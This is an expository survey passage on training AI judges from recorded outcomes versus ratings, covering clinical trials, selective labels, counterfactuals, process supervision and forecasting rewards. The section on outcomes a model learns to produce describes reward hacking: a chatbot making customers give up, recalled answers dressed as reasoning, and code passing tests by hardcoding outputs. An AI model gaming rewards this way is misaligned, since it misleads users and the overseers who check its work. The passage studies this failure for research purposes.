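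In the hospital data, the scores were also particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children. The researchers' centre interprets this as a sign that the system may be under-protecting them. The same pattern could arise if past placement decisions had raised other children's scores above their real risk of injury. The two explanations would require opposite corrections, and the published summaries don't show which is right.

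### Clinical errors and recovery in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to catch mistakes during patient visits. A language model reads the clinician's notes and shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for moderate concerns, or a red light that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Two studies of the tool used both expert ratings and reports of what happened to patients.

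*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered nearly 40,000 visits. Penda gave the AI tool to a random half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it read the notes from 5,666 visits and rated them for errors. Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visits to ask if they felt better. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

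*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later trial that again assigned Penda's clinicians at random and followed about 9,700 patients for 14 days. A treatment failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

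| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Odds of a better rating about 1.7 times as high with the tool |
| What happened to patients | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without | 2.2% treatment failures with the tool, 2.0% without |
| Patients with a known outcome | About 39% | About 99% |

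In both studies, the experts' ratings clearly improved, but any difference in patient outcomes could be due to chance. In the later trial, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the odds of failure were 23% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so the tool may have a modest benefit but is unlikely to have a large one.

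Ratings and recovery can diverge because most primary care patients get better even if their treatment is wrong. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Fewer than 5% of patients reached by telephone said they were not feeling better. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, is an error, but the patient may never notice any harm.

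Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes more than in the care, because the physicians judged what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. In the later trial, experts rated treatment plans as more appropriate with the tool, but correct antibiotic use among patients with a fever did not clearly differ (42% with the tool and 46% without). This subgroup was small, so the trial could have missed a real difference.

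Clinicians also did not always take the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts for Agweyu and colleagues judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57%. A label for the quality of the advice and a label for the patient's recovery would therefore often differ for reasons unrelated to the advice.

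The tool appeared more effective when language models rated the same kind of notes than when physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues note that this may be because a language model had already checked the notes during the visit, so clinicians had in effect been writing for a similar model. The models' ratings agreed with physicians' ratings more closely than physicians' ratings agreed with each other, but the tool and the model that graded it could still be biased toward the same kinds of notes.

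Patients' behaviour is not always the better label. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The researchers think that patients were satisfied because they had wanted medicine and got it. A judge trained to treat not going to another clinic as a sign of good care would learn to favour overprescribing.

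The treatment failures in the later trial were also partly a matter of judgement. A panel of family physicians decided whether each case met the definition of treatment failure, which included inappropriate prescriptions. The panel did not know which group a patient belonged to, so its judgements should not have favoured the tool.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Judging the risk that someone will misuse an AI model also involves prediction. Developers test whether a model can answer difficult biology questions, and some people take a high score as a sign that it could help an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. Hong and others (February 2026) measured laboratory work directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices and models from mid-2025. Access to the models made no clear difference to how many novices completed the full set of tasks. People who judged the risk from the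 models' written test scores would probably have expected a larger effect.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and more capable models have come out since. Completing a laboratory task is still a proxy for harm, but a closer one than a written test, because the novice has to turn the model's answer into physical work.

### Why injuries rarely work as training labels

The trials in Nairobi and in the laboratory measured recovery and task completion partly because serious injuries are too rare. In the 2026 clinic trial, 0.4% of patients without the tool and 0.3% of those with it went to hospital or died. By a common rule of thumb, a study that compares two equal groups needs roughly

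$$n\approx\frac{16}{p\,r^2}$$

people in each group, where $p$ is the usual rate of the event and $r$ is the proportion by which the change reduces it. To detect a one-quarter reduction in an event that affects 0.37% of patients, a trial would need about 70,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for similarities between patients who see the same clinician. This fits the simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite, which put the total at more than 100,000.

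The required number grows in proportion to the event's rarity. If one chatbot conversation in 100,000 led to an injury, the same comparison would take about 26 million conversations in each group. A popular chatbot has that many conversations, but its developer doesn't know how most of them turned out.

Harm is harder to detect when it is delayed. Unnecessary antibiotics contribute to drug-resistant infections, which can appear years later, too late to be caught by a telephone call at eight days or a follow-up at 14 days. By then it is almost impossible to trace the infection to a particular prescription.

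The person harmed may also not have taken part in the conversation. In the example of the wrong dose, the parent rates the chatbot, although it is the child who takes the medicine. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a convincing fraudulent email may be very satisfied with it, but the victim cannot give feedback. A resistant infection can spread to people who never visited the clinic. Approval ratings and follow-ups that contact only the user leave out all of these people.

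Even a developer that could trace every injury would have an ethical problem, because it would have to let dangerous answers through to learn their effects. Penda's first study shows how difficult this can be even in careful research. For clinicians without access to the tool, Penda ran it silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. These data are unusually informative because an unseen alert cannot change what happens next. In one case, a young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool issued several red alerts that the clinician could not see, and the patient died. The reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the death if the clinician had seen and followed them.

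Those clinicians were giving Penda's usual care, and nobody yet knew whether the tool helped, so there was a good case for the comparison. Hiding the alerts would be much harder to justify once a clinic had good evidence that they saved lives.

### Rated risk as a label for prevention

For a team that wants to prevent injuries, a careful estimate of risk may be the right label even where outcomes are available. The team has to decide whether to block an answer before anyone acts on it. If $p$ is the chance that the answer leads to an injury, $H$ the cost of the injury and $C$ the cost of blocking the answer, blocking is worthwhile when

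$$p\,H>C$$

If the team considers an injury 1,000 times as bad as a blocked answer, it should block any answer with a risk above 0.001. The answer with the wrong dose has a risk of 0.004, well above that threshold. Although one parent read the packaging, the answer is no safer for the next one.

A judge can learn very little from individual outcomes about a risk this small. If 1,000 parents received answers with the wrong dose, about 996 of the answers would be labelled "no harm". A judge that had to answer yes or no could call all of them harmless and be right about 99.6% of the time. A judge that predicts probabilities could learn the true risk, but it would need a great many examples. After 1,000 answers and about four injured children, the estimate of 0.004 would still have a standard error of 0.002. A pharmacist could recognise the danger from a single answer without anyone taking the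 medicine.

The main objection is that raters can be wrong about risk, and a team that never looks at injuries may not discover the mistake. The ratings in Nairobi were also noisy. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only 22% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The ratings also cannot be used as probabilities of injury, because physicians found errors in about half of the visits but very few patients were seriously harmed.

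A team can reduce these problems by asking raters to estimate the risk directly, with a question such as "If 1,000 parents received this answer, how many children would need treatment?" Raters who are asked only "Is this answer harmful?" have to choose among the four meanings themselves. Raters will often be unsure of the number, but the team can later compare their estimates with counts of injuries for whole groups of answers, as the Pittsburgh researchers did with groups of children. Where injuries are too few, the team can add evidence from reports of near misses, in which someone made a serious error but no one came to harm. A fall in injuries after the judge goes into use is harder to interpret, because a successful warning prevents the predicted injury.

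## How recorded outcomes can mislead

Training on recorded outcomes looks like the natural cure for the faults of proxy labels. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A judge should predict the target.
2. The recorded outcome is the target.
3. The record contains an outcome for every item that matters.
4. Each outcome reflects the item, and not luck or the judge's own influence.

If all four conditions hold, developers should train the judge on recorded outcomes. The first holds by definition, but the others often fail, and when they do, a judge trained on outcomes can be worse than one trained on ratings.

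The second premise can hold for one judge and fail for another trained on the same labels. *Augur* (2026) describes a set of 50 real product and policy changes. Each label records what happened to the change, for instance whether the organisation ended up with one rule for everyone or separate rules for two groups, and expressly not what an ideal decision-maker would have done. These labels suit a model that forecasts what organisations do, but a model meant to advise organisations would learn from them to recommend whatever organisations usually do, including their mistakes.

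Recorded outcomes are often both proxies and incomplete. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar et al., 2022) gives the example of a university that wants to admit students with potential. It uses grades as a proxy for potential, but discrimination can distort grades, and the university has them only for the students it admitted. Even if it corrected the distortion, it would still learn nothing about the applicants it turned away.

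### Outcomes that nobody recorded

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies selective labels in cases such as bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a magistrate released the defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates $P(Y=1\mid X,D=1)$, although the team training it wants $P(Y=1\mid X)$. Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is the information about the case, and $D=1$ is the decision that lets the outcome be seen. In the bail example, the model learns only how released defendants behave, and magistrates released those defendants because they expected good behavior.

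Suppose a software project has 1,000 issues, of which 400 suit newcomers. Experts fix 300 of the suitable issues before any newcomer gets to them. Newcomers resolve 80 of the remaining 100 and none of the unsuitable ones. A perfect judge of suitability would pick exactly the 400 suitable issues. But if the team counts a pick as correct only when a newcomer resolved it, as in RecGFI's data, the judge's precision is 80 out of 400, or 20%, and the team would probably reject it.

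The usual correction is to give each labelled item a weight equal to one divided by its chance of getting a label:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{P(D_i=1\mid x_i)}$$

Here a suitable issue had a 25% chance of exposure, that is, of staying open long enough for a newcomer to try it. Each success therefore counts four times, and the 80 successes become 320. The judge's precision rises to 320 out of 400, or 80%, which is the rate at which newcomers resolved the suitable issues they could try.

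The estimate of 320 is right only if experts did not choose by difficulty. If they took the easiest issues, newcomers might have resolved 290 of those 300, and the true figure would be 370. If they took the hardest, the figure could be far below 320. Without assuming anything about how experts chose, the team knows only that newcomers could have resolved between 80 and 380 of the suitable issues.

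The team also cannot see which issues are suitable, so it has to estimate the 25% chance of exposure from recorded features. If those features were unrelated to suitability, the team would find only that 700 of the 1,000 issues had stayed open to newcomers. Dividing the 80 successes by 70% would give about 114.

Weighting also becomes unreliable when exposure is rare. If experts left only 5 of 200 suitable crash reports to newcomers, each of the five would count 40 times, so one lucky fix would add 40 to the estimate. If experts left none, there would be nothing to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is common with selective labels, because people always make the same decision in clear cases. In New Hampshire, for example, someone arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the record may contain no outcomes for such defendants.

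Magistrates also see things that the dataset doesn't record, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. Weights based on the recorded features cannot correct for this confounding.

### A heart model that ranked patients backwards

Hidden information can make a judge's predictions less precise, and it can even reverse a ranking, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors confirm it with an invasive test, threading a tube into the arteries of the heart. Some forms of the disease show clearly on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but unstable angina can occur with a normal ECG.

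A doctor will usually order the invasive test for a patient with a normal ECG only if something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually sick, and a model given only the ECG learns that a normal recording is a bad sign.

Schubert and colleagues simulated this with a disease that doesn't show on the ECG in 70% of cases, and doctors who decide whom to test based mostly on the ECG and one other sign. The simulation's formulas imply the following risks of disease.

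| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whom doctors tested | 75% | 56% |
| Patients whom doctors did not test | 14% | 56% |

A model can be exactly right about the tested patients and still rank the untested ones in the wrong order. In the simulation, its AUC among untested patients was 0.38, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Weighting by the ECG alone did not prevent this reversal. Weighting by the true probability of being tested prevented it, but that used the sign that was not available to the model.

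The researchers then trained three ECG models on emergency patients at an American hospital who had undergone the invasive test. The models predicted which of these patients would need a stent or bypass surgery with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers also used the same scores to predict major cardiac events within 30 days in patients who had neither the invasive test nor a stress test. The AUC fell to between 0.38 and 0.48.

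In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on different labels from a Chinese dataset in which every patient had undergone the invasive test, then applied them to the untested American patients. A model trained to detect blocked arteries, which tend to show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71. One trained on unstable angina had an AUC of 0.31, meaning that patients who had a cardiac event tended to score lower than those who didn't. One trained on a label covering all forms of the disease had an AUC of 0.52.

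This pattern fits the explanation well, but the comparison is imperfect. A cardiac event within 30 days is a different outcome from needing a stent, and it can have other causes. Doctors may also spare very frail patients an invasive test, which would put some of the people most likely to die in the untested group for a different reason. Either way, a team should test its judge on the kinds of case that earlier decisions left out, even if that means using a rougher outcome.

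### Working around missing outcomes

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, observes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a method called contraction, which uses the differences between decision-makers.

Suppose a court assigns similar defendants to two magistrates. The lenient one releases 90 out of 100 and the strict one releases 70. The team takes the lenient magistrate's 90 released defendants and removes the 20 whom the model scores as riskiest, which leaves 70, the same number as the strict magistrate released. If 8 of these 70 missed their trial, compared with 12 of the strict magistrate's 70, the model did better at the same release rate. The comparison uses only released defendants, whose outcomes are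 all on record, so the team doesn't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

Contraction requires the two magistrates to have similar cases, and it cannot test the model on the ten defendants whom even the lenient magistrate jailed. It also evaluates a model but does not provide labels for training one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a more cautious method, reporting a range instead of a single figure for cases where the decision-maker saw more than the record contains. An exact figure requires assuming that the record explains who got a label and that everyone had some chance of getting one.

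De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' own decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. They used 83,311 calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County. Workers decide which calls to investigate, and the researchers knew whether a child was placed in foster care within two years only if workers had investigated the call. If the predicted chance that workers would investigate a call was below 5%, the researchers labelled it "no placement".

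Filling in these labels changed little on the real data, because there were few such calls. In a partly simulated version with more of them, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the calls that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed, and testing it on observed outcomes did not reveal the problem. The method assumes that experts are right when they all agree. If they share a prejudice, the model will learn it from the filled-in labels, a problem that outcome labels were meant to prevent.

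### Predictions that change what happens

Even a complete record shows only what happened after the decision that somebody took. The *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened after a different decision, and nobody can record it. Write $Y(1)$ for the outcome if a maintainer tags an issue for newcomers and $Y(0)$ for the outcome if the maintainer does not. With $D=1$ for a tagged issue, the record contains

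$$Y=D\,Y(1)+(1-D)\,Y(0)$$

so one of the two outcomes is missing for every issue. Suppose that a tag attracts newcomers and prompts experts to answer their questions.

| Issue | If tagged | If not tagged | What the maintainer did | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Resolved | Resolved | Tagged it | Resolved |
| B | Resolved | Unresolved | Tagged it | Resolved |
| C | Resolved | Unresolved | Left it untagged | Unresolved |
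| D | Unresolved | Unresolved | Left it untagged | Unresolved |

A judge trained on the last column learns to rate A and B as good issues and C and D as bad ones. But A would have turned out the same without the tag, and C would have turned out well with one. A maintainer with time to look after two issues should choose B and C, because their outcomes depend on the tag.

A warning can prevent the harm it predicts, unlike a tag, which helps bring about the success it predicts. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients with a 40% risk of a complication and 100 with a 20% risk. A warning system flags the first group, and treatment cuts their risk by three quarters. The record then shows 10 complications in the flagged group and 20 in the other. A new judge trained on this record would rate the flagged patients as safer. If the clinic followed that rating and treated only the second group, the expected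 number of complications would rise from 30 to 45 (40 in the first group and 5 in the second).

Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and others that found this error in risk models, which underestimated the risk of high-risk people who would respond best to help. They also note that which outcome is missing depends on the purpose. A school that offers tutoring needs to know how a pupil would do without it, while a bank needs to know how an applicant would do with a loan. Adding the past decision to the model's features can help a team estimate both kinds of outcome, but only if the record also captures why some people got help and others did not.

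In medicine, a prediction can make itself come true. Doctors who expect that a comatose patient will not recover may withdraw life support, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates its model against the actual outcome only for patients whose outcome is certain. For the rest, experts guess what would have happened. The paper calls these guesses imperfect but clinically meaningful. They are also ratings, so part of the outcome data is the kind of label that outcomes were meant to replace.

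Missing outcomes and influence can combine when a team keeps retraining its judge on recent results. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In lending terms, suppose every applicant would repay, and nine in ten are type A and the rest type B. The scoring model has one adjustable number, zero or higher, and raising it favours type B at the expense of type A. If every applicant's repayment were recorded, the best value would be zero, which treats the types alike. But a lender that starts with any value above zero lends only to type B and sees all of them repay. The next round of training then raises the number to its maximum.

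The applicants in this example do not react to the model, so the missing outcomes alone cause the harm. The example requires a model too simple to score the two types separately, and real models are usually more flexible. The proposed remedy assigns each rejected applicant a range for the chance of repayment and trains the model against the worst case within it. In lending simulations, this performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. The method depends on the range being correct, and a range wide enough to be safe may give the lender little information.

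### Good decisions with bad results

Some outcomes are poor measures of the quality of a decision even when they are complete and unaffected by the judge. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that the result usually depends on events outside the decision-maker's control. The paper accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the person had good incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

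People find it hard to ignore results even when they mean to. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles, together with their results. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, although 8% of patients die from the operation. The students had all the information that the doctor had, but they still rated the doctor's thinking as better if the patient survived than if he died. Students who were asked whether the outcome should count said that it should not.

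Hindsight ratings, such as those in RLHS, improve if the rater learns a fact that was already settled when the advice was given, such as whether the television has an 8K screen. But when the rater learns how a gamble turned out, the rating partly reflects luck that the adviser could not have foreseen.

With enough data, luck averages out. A judge that sees thousands of these operations will correctly learn that about 92% of patients survive. But small samples can mislead. Suppose two surgeons each perform 50 similar operations, and the true death rate is 8% for one and 12% for the other. The worse surgeon will have fewer deaths about one time in five.

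Recording outcomes only as successes or failures also causes an error that more data will not remove. Suppose a research grant costs 1 unit and has a 40% chance of producing something worth 10. It gains 3 units on average but fails more often than it succeeds. A judge trained on the label "succeeded" or "failed" would correctly predict failure, and a funder that approved only likely successes would reject every such proposal. The label needs to record how much each project was worth.

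### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Luck is easier to study in mathematics, because people can check the reasoning as well as the result. *Outcome supervision* labels a solution by its final answer, while *process supervision* labels each step. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight, outcome supervision marks the whole solution as wrong, while process supervision marks the first seven steps as right and shows where the error is. If two errors happen to cancel out, outcome supervision marks the solution as right.

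*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school math problems. The models wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model trained on final answers. People checked the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers.

| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind right answers |
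|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions by people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions by people | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Checking only the final answers would show little difference between the two kinds of training. The rates of reasoning errors differ much more, though these figures are noisy. The 12.4%, for example, would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

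Uesato and colleagues write that no model rewarded directly for final answers got its reasoning error below 12.4%. This holds only for models that had not first learned from people's worked solutions, because one model that did reached 3.7%. They also found that outcome labels worked better when used to train a reward model. A model that began with just five worked examples, and then trained against a reward model built from final answers, had a reasoning error of 5.5%. The reward model's scores agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. The researchers warn that this may be specific to their dataset, where the answers are whole numbers that are hard to reach by accident, so a correct answer is good evidence of correct steps.

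*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found that training a reward model on labels for each step of a solution had a clear advantage over training it on final answers for harder problems. A model trained on 800,000 human-labelled steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams. A model trained on final answers scored 63.8% on the same exams, barely more than the 61.3% from a majority vote.

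The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. Labels for each step gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's verdicts on whole solutions came second, and automatic checks of the final answer came third. The researchers attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the automatic check counts as correct.

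*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded for correct final answers went from poor results to near the maximum in competitions such as AIME within a year, but adds that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". Outcome training can also teach models to check steps to some extent. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also became better at finding the first mistake. On tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions, two models that reason at length improved by 5.4 and 4.5 points, less than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that an agent often fails because it left something out or looked in the wrong place, so there may be no single wrong step to find.

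Step labels also have drawbacks. People have to read each step, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that rewarding steps can lead to long or unnecessary reasoning. Most of the evidence that step labels help comes from mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the benefit carries over to fields like medicine and law. A doctor can reason well from incomplete information and still be mistaken, so raters may disagree about the steps of a diagnosis as much as about its conclusion.

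### Outcomes that a model learns to produce

Unlike luck, gaming can increase as training goes on. Suppose a company rewards a support chatbot whenever a customer does not write again within a week. Before the company used this silence for training, it may have been quite a good sign that the problem was solved. But the chatbot can earn the reward either by solving the problem or by making customers give up. Both leave the same record, so if making them give up is easier, training will favour it.

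*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted solutions that reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning into six types. In the type that the paper considers most critical, the solution jumps to the right answer without a derivation that supports it. The researchers asked the models for the answers directly and linked these jumps to recalled answers. The paper calls this link a correlation, since some of the problems may have been easy or had guessable answers. A model that remembers the answer can receive the full reward without solving the problem, and its written solution then misleads anyone who tries to learn from it or check it.

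In one study, researchers replaced the final-answer reward with a score from a model that marks the reasoning against criteria written for each problem. Models trained on this score consistently did better. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and people filtered them, so the method works only on problems that existing models can already handle. Software tests can also mislead, since a program can pass them by returning the expected outputs without doing the calculation.

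Judging steps instead of outcomes does not end the problem, because the judge of steps is usually a trained model with faults that can be exploited. *VeriGate* (2026) describes final-answer rewards as difficult to game when the checker is trustworthy, and rewards from step models as open to bias and gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same comparison. A team that drops a reliable check on the final answer loses a reward that is hard to game, and *VeriGate* aims to add step labels while keeping that check. The company with the support chatbot has less to lose by having people read some of the conversations, because the customer's silence is not a reliable check.

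### Judgements that no later event can settle

Some tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof, can be done correctly or incorrectly but do not end in an answer that a program can compare with the record. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a language model to check proofs and used its verdicts to reward a second model that writes them. The checker can be wrong, but a careful mathematician could in principle find the error by reading the proof.

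Recorded outcomes may not settle whether a rule is fair. Suppose a popular school must choose between admitting pupils by lottery and by exam. Several years later, it could count the graduates, parents' appeals and families who moved away under each rule. Those figures may matter to the decision, but someone who believes that every child deserves an equal chance could still prefer the lottery even if the exam produced more graduates. An AI judge trained on the number of appeals would learn which rules people contest, which depends partly on who knows how to appeal.

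Recorded outcomes can mislead about taste in the same way. A publisher can train a judge on sales, and the judge may learn to predict them well, but a poem that sells badly is not necessarily bad. If the publisher wants to know what its editors would admire, it has to ask them. It can make their ratings more careful by letting them reread the poem a month later or hear each other's reasons. The editors' opinion is then the target, as the forum members' opinion was for toxicity, and sales would be the proxy.

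## Ways to collect labels tied to outcomes

A team can avoid some of these problems by deciding how to record outcomes before it starts using a judge. Suppose an internet provider runs a chatbot for customers whose connection keeps dropping, and wants a judge to pick out the conversations that solved the problem. Its only labels so far are the "helpful" or "not helpful" clicks that every customer has to make to close the chat. It could collect better labels in six steps.

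1. **Name the target.** "The connection works" and "the chatbot gave the best advice available" are different targets, because a line can fail again after good advice. If the target is itself a judgement, such as whether the chatbot was polite, raters need instructions for doubtful cases. Without them, as Guerdan and colleagues found, a team may choose the wrong judge.
2. **Choose an event and a waiting period.** The provider might count a conversation as successful if the same fault does not return within 14 days. A shorter wait misses faults that return late, and a longer one delays training and gives unrelated faults more time to appear. Every conversation needs the full 14 days before it gets a label. Otherwise yesterday's conversations will look successful because nothing has had time to go wrong.
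3. **Freeze the features.** The provider saves the conversation and the customer's file as they stood when the chat ended. A file opened later may mention a technician's visit, which gives the answer away.
4. **Link each conversation to its event.** An identification number for the line is safer than a guess based on similar wording. The provider also has to decide in advance what to do about customers who move house or cancel.
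5. **Record outcomes for a random sample, whatever score the judge gave.** If the provider checks only the conversations with low scores, it will never find the failures among those with high scores. It can check all the doubtful conversations as long as it also checks, say, one in 50 of the rest and counts each of those 50 times. This is exposure weighting with known chances, because the provider set them itself.
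6. **Audit the links.** Someone reads a sample of the matched conversations and faults to see whether they belong together. In the study of repairs to AI-written code, this kind of check showed that most of the apparent failures were false matches.

Step 5 concerns which outcomes the provider records, so it puts nobody at risk, unlike sending customers the answers the judge would have blocked.

A random sample stops being random if many people don't respond. Suppose the provider phones 1,000 customers, 400 answer, and 60% of those have a working connection. The true rate among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 24%, if nobody else's connection works, to 84%, if everybody else's does. Technical records of the line avoid this problem.

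Some faults clear up by themselves, so to measure what the advice changed, the provider would have to assign customers at random to different versions of the chatbot.

### Forecasts that events have settled

News events supply outcome labels in large numbers, because anyone can look up later whether a court ruled or a company merged. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used such events to train a language model, Qwen3-32B, to give probabilities. They generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen after a cutoff date and gave Qwen only news articles from before it. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles and recorded whether each event had happened, without seeing Qwen's forecasts. All the training events took place after Qwen's original training data ended, so it could not have learned the outcomes from that data.

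Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

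$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the best strategy is to report the true chance. A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. It lets a model learn probabilities even though each event's outcome is only a yes or a no. Turtel and colleagues used another proper rule as the reward, the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. They kept the Brier score for testing.

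They tested the model on 500 new questions of their own and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site. The calibration error in the table measures how far forecasts are from observed frequencies. With well-calibrated forecasts, events given a probability of about 70% happen about 70% of the time.

| Model | Brier score, own questions | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, own questions | Calibration error, Metaculus |
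|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.173 | 0.218 |
| The same, seven forecasts combined | 0.248 | 0.239 | 0.186 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.060 | 0.104 |

On Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score by 27% and roughly halved the calibration error. On the researchers' own questions, the Brier score fell by 19%. The untrained model was a weak baseline, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

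A remedy that takes less computing is to leave the model unchanged and adjust its probabilities with a formula fitted to past results. *Future-as-Label* doesn't test this. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing budgets. *Future-as-Label* has four authors, all from Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose platform generated the data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have published the data and the trained model, so others can check the result.

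Turtel and colleagues treat the second model's mistakes about what happened as noise, which is reasonable if the mistakes are random. But if that model tends to answer "no" whenever newspapers didn't cover an event, Qwen will learn to give obscure events too low a probability. The researchers also discarded questions that the second model could not settle confidently, which may leave out the events hardest to forecast.

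The training algorithm can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast is worse by 0.32. On average the 70% forecast is better by 0.04, as a proper scoring rule ensures. But the version of GRPO described earlier divides rewards by their standard deviation, and with only two forecasts this makes the gap between them the same size whether or not the event happens. The 90% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so training will favour it.

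*AlphaBet* (2026) analyses this problem for events with several possible results. It reports that the division made probabilities worse but left accuracy largely unchanged, so a team that looked only at accuracy would miss the damage. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting the group's average reward without dividing.

The same forecast is optimal under every proper scoring rule, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that the rules can give different learning signals when data are limited. For example, the logarithmic rule penalises a wrong forecast of 99% twice as heavily as a wrong forecast of 90%, while the Brier rule penalises it about 1.2 times as heavily (0.98 against 0.81).

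### Asking users again later

The news rarely covers the results of a chatbot's advice, so a developer may have to ask the user what happened. RLHS simulated the results. Gebreegziabher and colleagues instead built a browser extension that waits for a real event before it asks for a second rating. Their small trial is more useful as a test of the method than as evidence about chatbots.

The extension finds events by reading the user's email. It first checks that an email and an earlier conversation share one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping. It then divides the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If the result is above 0.5, it asks for the second rating.

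This rule depends heavily on length. An email with 60 different words cannot score above 0.2 against a conversation with 300, even if every word in the email also appears in the conversation. The extension could therefore miss a short booking confirmation that followed a long discussion.

On average, participants gave their second rating 44 hours after the first. That is long enough to try a recipe or check a fact, but too short to find out whether a holiday went well. The extension worked only with Gmail in Chrome and missed conversations on phones. Homework accounted for 69% of the conversations it captured, so a judge trained on these ratings would learn a lot about homework help and little about travel.

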